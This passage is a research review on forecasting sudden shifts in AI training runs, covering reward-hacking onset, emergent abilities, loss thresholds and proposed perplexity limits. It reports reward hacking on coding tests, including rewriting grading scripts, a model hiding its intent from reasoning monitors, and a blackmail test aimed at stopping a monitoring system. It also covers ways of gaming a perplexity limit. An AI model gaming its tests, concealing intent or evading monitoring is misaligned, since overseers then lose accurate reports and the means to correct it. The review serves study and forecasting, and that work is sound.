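A low reward spread is an ambiguous warning signal. It appeared to give 50 steps of warning in FrozenLake, but in the slot-machine game it came before the best performance of the run, and in Sokoban there was no warning. The spread can fall because the agent is improving. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.50 to 0.22 as the success rate rises from 50% to 95%. In FrozenLake, performance was close to its best when the spread fell, so the signal would have looked the same in a healthy run.

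Rising entropy has a similar problem. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models on household tasks, online shopping and search. Entropy tended to surge after reward plateaued. In the shopping task, one model's reward dropped abruptly after the surge, but elsewhere entropy surged while reward stayed flat. An alarm based on rising entropy would have caught that collapse but also raised false alarms.

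*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports the sharpest collapse in these studies, in a seven-billion-parameter model. The model solved 60.8% of the test problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% 400 steps later, and it never recovered. Over the same period, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, the model had almost nothing to learn from. Answer length would have been worth monitoring, but the reported figures don't show whether it changed before accuracy did.

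This model's training used Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates on tokens where the model is already confident and the reward would make it more confident. Verma recommends the same method for stabilising a run after an alarm. It may well help in many runs, but developers who use it still need to monitor training.

The starting model may also matter. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) trained several models to reason more briefly and found that those with better mathematics scores at the start tended to collapse later. That could help a developer choose which model to train, but it can't be used to predict when a particular run will collapse.

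### Would anything have shown reward hacking earlier?

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, broader misbehaviour rose when the model learned to cheat on its coding tests. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect in an open environment in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Each training run lasted only 24 steps.

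The misalignment score combined ten measures, one of which tested whether the model would use or plan blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that monitors it. The score rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Hacking therefore marks the change well, but it gave no clear advance warning.

Hacking doesn't always bring wider misalignment. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, it still learned to hack, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that hadn't learned to hack. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested. A forecaster would need to know how the training presented the hack as well as how often it occurred.

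Asking a model about reward hacking before reinforcement learning can be misleading. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. These models then spoke well of hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of the hacks they would later learn. These results suggested that learning to hack would be less likely to make them misaligned. After reinforcement learning, however, they were more misaligned than the ordinary reward hackers, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The only early sign of trouble was in the blackmail scenario, where they already behaved worse before reinforcement learning.

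Since misalignment and hacking rose together, hacking itself is the more promising target for a forecast, but forecasting it requires a definite point of onset. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training reward with a cleaner reward that the known shortcuts don't inflate. Onset is the first training step at which both the gap between the rewards and the use of shortcuts among high-scoring answers pass their thresholds. The paper repeats this calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common result. By this measure, models learned to exploit a grader's bias toward a certain tone or wording fairly early, and learned to praise their own answers later.

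How often a model hacks before training does not reliably predict how soon hacking will become common. In 325 runs on coding problems in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its attempts were hacks. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance all changed the timing. These results are good evidence for the argument in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that hacking depends on how training unfolds, and not only on loopholes in the reward.

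They therefore built a simulator of the whole run. For each problem, it stores the probability that the model will solve it correctly, hack it or do something else. One simulated step works as follows:

1. Take the next problems in the planned order and draw random outcomes from their current probabilities.
2. Compare each outcome's reward with the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. Update the probabilities on *all* problems, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

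In simplified form, the update is

S′ ∝ α(B)·S + β(B),

where S holds the current probabilities, S′ the new ones, and B the outcomes just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing habits, and β adds new ones. Deng and colleagues learned both from ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then simulated eight new training recipes for a four-billion-parameter model 100 times each, without looking at any training on those recipes.

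| Forecast | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe itself | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Surprisingly, the simulation predicted onset more accurately than real runs of the same recipe, partly because onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is a rough estimate. Deng and colleagues also scored both forecasts against the median of only five other runs. If two such medians differ by 23.5% on average, a perfect forecast of the true median would still miss by about 17%. The simulator's 11.3% error is therefore probably partly due to luck, but it ranks the recipes well.

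Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to delay hacking. They designed new orders for the training problems and trained with four that the simulator rated well. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four simpler orders. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one of the simpler orders deliberately put the problems most open to hacking early. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, also made hacking take over earlier, possibly because honest solutions were rare among the hard problems left for the end.

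This is the strongest forecast of an abrupt shift in an agent so far, and Deng and colleagues made it before the runs they were predicting. But they knew the two loopholes in advance and had a detector for each. The simulator has only one category for hacking, and it can't estimate the starting probability of a hack that nobody has thought to look for.

Even a known hack may be too rare at the start of training to measure by counting how often it occurs. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate such small probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions and collected the reasoning it then produced. They gave the original model the opening words of this reasoning and let it finish, then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way on its own.

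Early estimates were typically between several hundred and 100,000 times too low, but their trend over two or three early readings perfectly separated the 6 cases in which a type of hack would become common from the 10 in which it would not. EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy, since 8 of the 10 negative cases came from models that nobody had trained to hack. The models that were trained to hack learned from examples, not by reinforcement, so the method has not yet been tested on reinforcement learning, which it was designed for.

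The estimates were low because many early hacks looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and found none in 62.5% of hacks at an early checkpoint, compared with 16.7% at a later one. A monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of intent would have missed many of the early hacks. It may also miss later ones if the model learns to hide its intent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini first learned open hacks, such as rewriting the grading script, and then learned to hide its intent under stronger training pressure. For an early warning, it seems safer to check what the code does.

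### What AlphaZero knew, and when

Direct evidence from self-play is older and scarcer. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple linear models could detect human chess concepts in its network's internal activity, at every layer and at many points in training. The concepts came largely from existing chess programs, so researchers could choose what to look for before AlphaZero finished training.

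Many concepts became readable from AlphaZero's network at about the same time, early in training, and its choice of moves changed rapidly at that point too. The internal measurements therefore changed along with the shift in play but did not clearly precede it. At first, AlphaZero judged positions mainly by material, meaning which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. A second training run developed in a very similar way, which suggests that chance had little effect on the order of these changes.

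Chess is a favourable case for a forecaster because people have been naming its ideas for centuries. Even so, a linear model can detect concepts in the network that have no influence on its play.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A bridge in Hex is a pair of stones that the opponent can't easily cut apart. The study found that AlphaZero's network contained some information about bridges before it could use them, and that it couldn't play them properly until about 60% of the way through training.

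The study also tested the network with and without its search, which looks ahead by trying out moves. Success with search rose before success without it. This makes sense because AlphaZero trains its network to copy the moves that the search selects, so the search results preview what the network is about to learn. Developers could try the same test on other agents by giving a saved copy extra time to look ahead, though this would reveal only strategies that the search can find.

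### A poker player with no choices left

In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) deliberately caused abrupt shifts by changing the rules. The main game was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player puts in one chip and receives one card. A player can check or bet one more chip, and a player who faces a bet can call or fold. Two simple learning agents played 20,000 games, and the first player lost some of its options halfway through.

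| Change halfway through | First player's average result afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | −0.034 |
| It can't open with a bet, but can still call or fold | −0.065 |
| It can only check and then fold | −0.926 |
| The same, but both players have stopped learning | −0.141 |
| The same, but the opponent plays a fixed equilibrium strategy | −0.228 |

At equilibrium, the first player loses 0.056 chips per game. After 10,000 games of stable play, a rule change removed all its choices, and its results collapsed within four games on average. Anyone who knew about the rule change could have calculated the first player's new average loss. The opponent's best reply is to bet every time and take the chip, but its exploration setting still makes it check by chance in 7.5% of games. The first player breaks even on average in those games, so it should lose 0.925 chips per game overall.

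According to Kujur, agents avoid collapse if they keep even one decision that they reach in play. The Kuhn poker result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the game has an equilibrium in which the first player never opens with a bet, so losing that option does not hurt a good player. Leduc poker, a larger game, offers some further support. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, a shorter account of the work, reports a loss in Leduc of 0.31 when the player had no choices and 0.10 when it kept one decision point.

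Kujur's own formula implies that the value of a remaining decision matters as well as its existence. If a player reaches the decision with probability ρ, and good play there earns v instead of the forced result f, the guaranteed improvement is

ρ(v − f).

A decision that comes up in 1% of games adds at most a hundredth of what it would add if it came up in every game, so counting the decisions that are left is not enough to predict a collapse.

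The collapse was equally severe whether the rule change came early, midway or late in training, so its severity did not depend on the length of the earlier plateau. No signal in the first 10,000 games could have predicted the collapse, because the rule change was imposed from outside. A developer could test for this weakness by removing an option from a saved copy of the agent, but the opponent must keep learning during the test. With both players frozen, the loss was only 0.141, so the test would have missed most of the danger.

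None of these self-play experiments tests how long agents stay at an equilibrium before random mistakes move them out of it. The hide-and-seek experiment, which used only three seeds, doesn't either. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues checked their escape-time formulas on simple learners that keep a score for each action, not on deep networks. In all of this work, the link between escape-time theory and deep self-play therefore remains an analogy.

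A direct test would be to copy one deep agent mid-plateau, train the copies with different random seeds, and record when each changes strategy. If rare mistakes end the plateau, the waiting times should follow an exponential distribution whose average grows exponentially with batch size. Thirty copies would give an estimate of the average wait to within about 18%, if all of them changed strategy before the compute ran out.

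## Can a jump be forecast from smaller or earlier models?

The warning signals discussed so far all come from the run that is about to shift. Developers of large language models train models in series, so they can also test smaller and older models before training the next one, and try to predict whether it will do something that none of them can.

A jump of this kind is a difference in score between finished networks of different sizes. It may look sudden on a plot of score against model size, but the plot doesn't show how quickly any one network learned the skill.

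### Twenty correct steps in a row

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models, and that a smoother score would show steady progress.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and, as in Huang and colleagues' chained problems, one wrong step spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p solves the task with probability p²⁰.

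| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, raising accuracy per step from 0.8 to 0.95 raises success on the whole task from about 1% to 36%. If each new model gains five percentage points per step, a test of 100 such tasks will show almost no successes for several generations and then a steep rise. Scoring each step separately would show steady progress throughout.

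Even then, the forecast for the whole task is less precise than the forecast for a step. If the forecaster expects a per-step accuracy of 0.95 and the next model's is 0.93 or 0.97, its success rate on the whole task will be 23% or 54% instead of the predicted 36%.

A smooth score may explain a jump afterwards, but it can predict one only if someone chose the score before the jump. Restricted loss in modular addition has the same weakness.

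Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, add that the outcome people care about may itself be all or nothing. They also found that smoother scores don't always remove the jump. When they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in subjects such as law and computer science) and CommonsenseQA, that probability still rose suddenly on both.

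### A threshold in the loss

Many researchers now compare models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.07. Raschka notes that this measures prediction and not success at any task.

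In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between a model's loss and its benchmark scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever the model's size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set, and school mathematics problems in both languages), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

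Du and colleagues also tried smoother scores, including the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities for the four options and the right answer. Lower is better. The score began to fall before the loss reached the threshold of 2.2, but the models did no better than 0.75 until they crossed it. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, while one that picks an option at random with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore means only that a model that is still guessing has become less confident, which is not an early warning of a jump.

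This threshold would have been hard to predict. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks. A forecaster with only those models could not have known that scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.2, or that they would rise at all. Du and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have, and they conclude that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the scores of weaker models.

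A known loss threshold can help predict when a related model will make the same jump, because developers can predict loss quite well from model size and data. But the threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would differ with other text or another tokenizer.

### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues found a way to locate a threshold using only models that haven't reached it. They noticed that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, makes the jump appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. Their method extrapolates this pattern backwards:

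1. Take saved copies of a model, at various levels of loss, that all score near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune them on different numbers of examples, D. For each D, find the loss E at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the curve E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. Read off the value of E when D is only the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.60 with 1,000 examples and 2.46 with 250. The predicted threshold for a prompt with 5 examples is then 2.06 if α is 1 and 2.23 if α is 2. The two curves differ by only about 0.03 at 60 examples, so even with a third measurement there, the prediction depends on very careful measurements with small numbers of examples. Snell and colleagues therefore gave the smallest sets the most weight.

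In tests on each of four benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump, the method predicted the threshold to within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases it worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

If loss falls as the −0.05 power of compute, roughly the exponent in the first scaling laws for language models, then a fourfold increase in compute lowers a loss of 2 by only about 0.13. An error of 0.1, the largest that Snell and colleagues' bound allows, would therefore use up most of the advance notice. They also estimated a probability for each possible threshold, which is more useful to a planner than a single number. These estimates peaked near the true value but had a fairly long tail.

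This method forecasts when a jump will come, though Snell and colleagues applied it to jumps that had already happened. The forecaster has to name the ability and collect examples of it, so the method can't reveal an ability nobody has thought of.

### The same size with a different seed

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the threshold can also depend on the random seed, whereas these methods treat it as a fixed property of the task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and a group that had not, with few in between.

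As the networks grew, the share in the successful group rose gradually. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, which can make this gradual rise look like a sudden jump. The table shows this for an invented series of five sizes.

| Model size | Chance that a run learns the skill | Chance that the first success comes at this size, with one run per size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
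| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

Two laboratories using the same method could see the jump three model sizes apart without either making a mistake. A laboratory could even see the skill appear at size 2, vanish at size 3 and return at size 4. A forecast for a single large run should therefore be a probability, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the chance of success depends on size.

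The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score based on the loss of the worst-predicted token. Each network really had either learned the general method or failed to, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation can't account for all such jumps.

Language models show a similar split. Training large models from scratch many times is too expensive, so researchers took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% MMLU, some copies still scored near zero, but others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. Above 20% MMLU, every copy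 scored roughly 25% or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies reached that level at 10% MMLU. Much of this jump therefore came from learning to answer with one of the four options, and much less of it from knowing the answer.

A rare success in a small model can be an early sign of what larger models will do reliably. If a tenth of small runs learn a skill, training with 29 different seeds gives a 95% chance of at least one success. On the addition task, some runs first succeeded at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs did. Networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were, so more seeds would not have helped.

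### Extending a reinforcement learning curve

Forecasting from smaller amounts of compute is also possible in reinforcement learning. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of language models in 2025, and used them to predict performance in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Such a curve has the form

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (Cₘ/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, Cₘ the compute at which the score is halfway there, and B the steepness.

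While C is much smaller than Cₘ, the gain is close to (A − R₀)(C/Cₘ)^B, so a higher ceiling that takes longer to reach can look the same as a lower ceiling that takes less time. The table compares two invented runs that both start at 20%, with B = 1.

| Compute spent | Ceiling 60%, halfway at 10,000 GPU-hours | Ceiling 90%, halfway at 17,500 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.2% |
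| 10,000 | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 79.6% |

After 500 GPU-hours the runs are indistinguishable, and after 2,000 they differ by half a percentage point, which ordinary noise could hide. By 10,000 the difference is clear. Such curves are therefore useful for deciding whether to continue a run that is already improving, but they are of little use during a plateau. A smooth curve fitted before a jump like the one in Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles would not predict it.

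### OpenAI's curve since GPT-3.5

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques for building AI systems harness the intelligence of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Pachocki therefore proposes tracking how good the predictor is, as measured by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Pachocki also gives figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, data of a kind that laboratories rarely share.

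Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe log-perplexity data for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample from OpenAI's own codebase. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain report that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before.

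| Period | Fall per year | Yearly rise in the typical probability of the right token | Time to fall by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2% | 4.5 years |
| since February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% | 8 months |

(The typical probability is the geometric mean, e raised to minus the log-perplexity.)

Any forecast that depends on loss also needs a forecast of the loss itself. Someone who extended the older trend in February 2026 would have expected loss to fall by about 0.017 over the next nine months. The new trend gives a fall of 0.117, which is more than the whole fall between GPT-3.5 and early 2026. Even a forecaster who knew the exact loss threshold for an ability could therefore have expected it to arrive in years when it would arrive within months.

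The last column also lets us convert Snell and colleagues' error into time. Losses on different texts aren't directly comparable, but on OpenAI's scale an error of 0.1 would have corresponded to four and a half years at the old pace and corresponds to eight months at the new one.

The shape of the curve is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. It is also unclear whether the figures were adjusted for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total surprise at a passage is 200. The log-perplexity is 0.8 if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 if it cuts it into 200, although the model predicts the passage equally well. A change to longer tokens could therefore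 have hidden some progress in the flat part of the curve, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

The present pace also cannot continue indefinitely. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. One problem Pachocki lists with the measure is that nobody knows how high this floor is.

### What will the next level bring?

Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a similar burst of breakthroughs next in AI training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

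This forecast names both an ability and a date, which most warning signals don't. Extending the curve can help predict the date but not the ability, because an average over code tokens doesn't distinguish training algorithms from other skills. Pachocki has to infer the ability from the order in which earlier ones arrived and from knowledge of what current models can nearly do. That may well be a good basis for a guess, but the curve doesn't test that guess.

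Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity. Matching abilities to levels afterwards is much easier, since every ability has to appear at some level. Pachocki's forecast would be a real test if OpenAI wrote down in advance what counts as a breakthrough in training algorithms and the range of log-perplexity in which it should occur.

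### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

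Kaplan compared the loss of OpenAI's models with a composite score of their abilities. The figures below come from Lorica and from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
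| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with hardly any change in loss. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a forecast based on loss would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

Pretraining loss can also stay flat for years while models' abilities change rapidly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining losses, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The score between hiders and seekers likewise stays flat when both improve together.

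Du and colleagues' result is compatible with these figures. They found that equal loss meant equal ability among models that had only been pretrained, whereas GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ mainly in their training after that stage. Loss can therefore still be a good guide to a model's ability before reinforcement learning but a poor one afterward.

Recent pretraining gains seem to matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that appear on Kaplan's charts. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. But we can't tell from one model how much of the gain came from pretraining, since its reinforcement learning may have improved too.

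The same report gives a reason to base forecasts on loss rather than compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, often far less. A forecaster who expected new abilities only from much larger training runs would not have predicted those advances.

### What a limit on loss would do to the next jump

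Pachocki published the data partly to support a safety proposal. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. The objections to this plan also apply to relying on loss for forecasts.

A developer can make a model's log-perplexity worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be highly capable, but its log-perplexity would be infinite because it gives some of the actual text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that at once. A subtler version might give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens, which would raise the log-perplexity by up to 0.14.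 At the 2026 pace, that would hide more than ten months of progress.

Kaplan raises the same problem and adds that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit could therefore keep the published curve flat while progress moves to reinforcement learning, which the curve doesn't measure.

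Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think it is plausible that further training alone could turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build even more capable ones without crossing the limit.

They worry most about progress that developers discover but don't use, because researchers can keep finding better training methods while a limit holds. If a laboratory held its loss constant for six months and research continued at the 2026 pace, lifting the limit could lower the loss by about 0.08 in a single model, as much as three and a half years of progress at the older rate. A limit might therefore make the next jump more abrupt, though its timing would be easier to know because the developers would choose when to lift the limit.

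Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They expect auditors to catch the worst cheating, and argue that a delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer that the proposal also restrict research on pretraining methods. Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but only after the training that produced them.

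### The link to an agent's strategies

Two reinforcement learning runs that start from the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, one such run could learn to switch from the key to the hammer while another never did, so nobody could have predicted this difference from loss measured before the runs split.

Better pretraining can make a shift happen earlier. If a new base model uses a successful strategy in 1 attempt in 10,000 and the old one did so in 1 in a million, the first success should come about a hundred times sooner, even if the reinforcement learning is unchanged. The strategy may then seem to appear suddenly in the new generation. A behaviour this rare barely affects an average over a large sample of text, so the developer has to measure directly how often the base model uses it.
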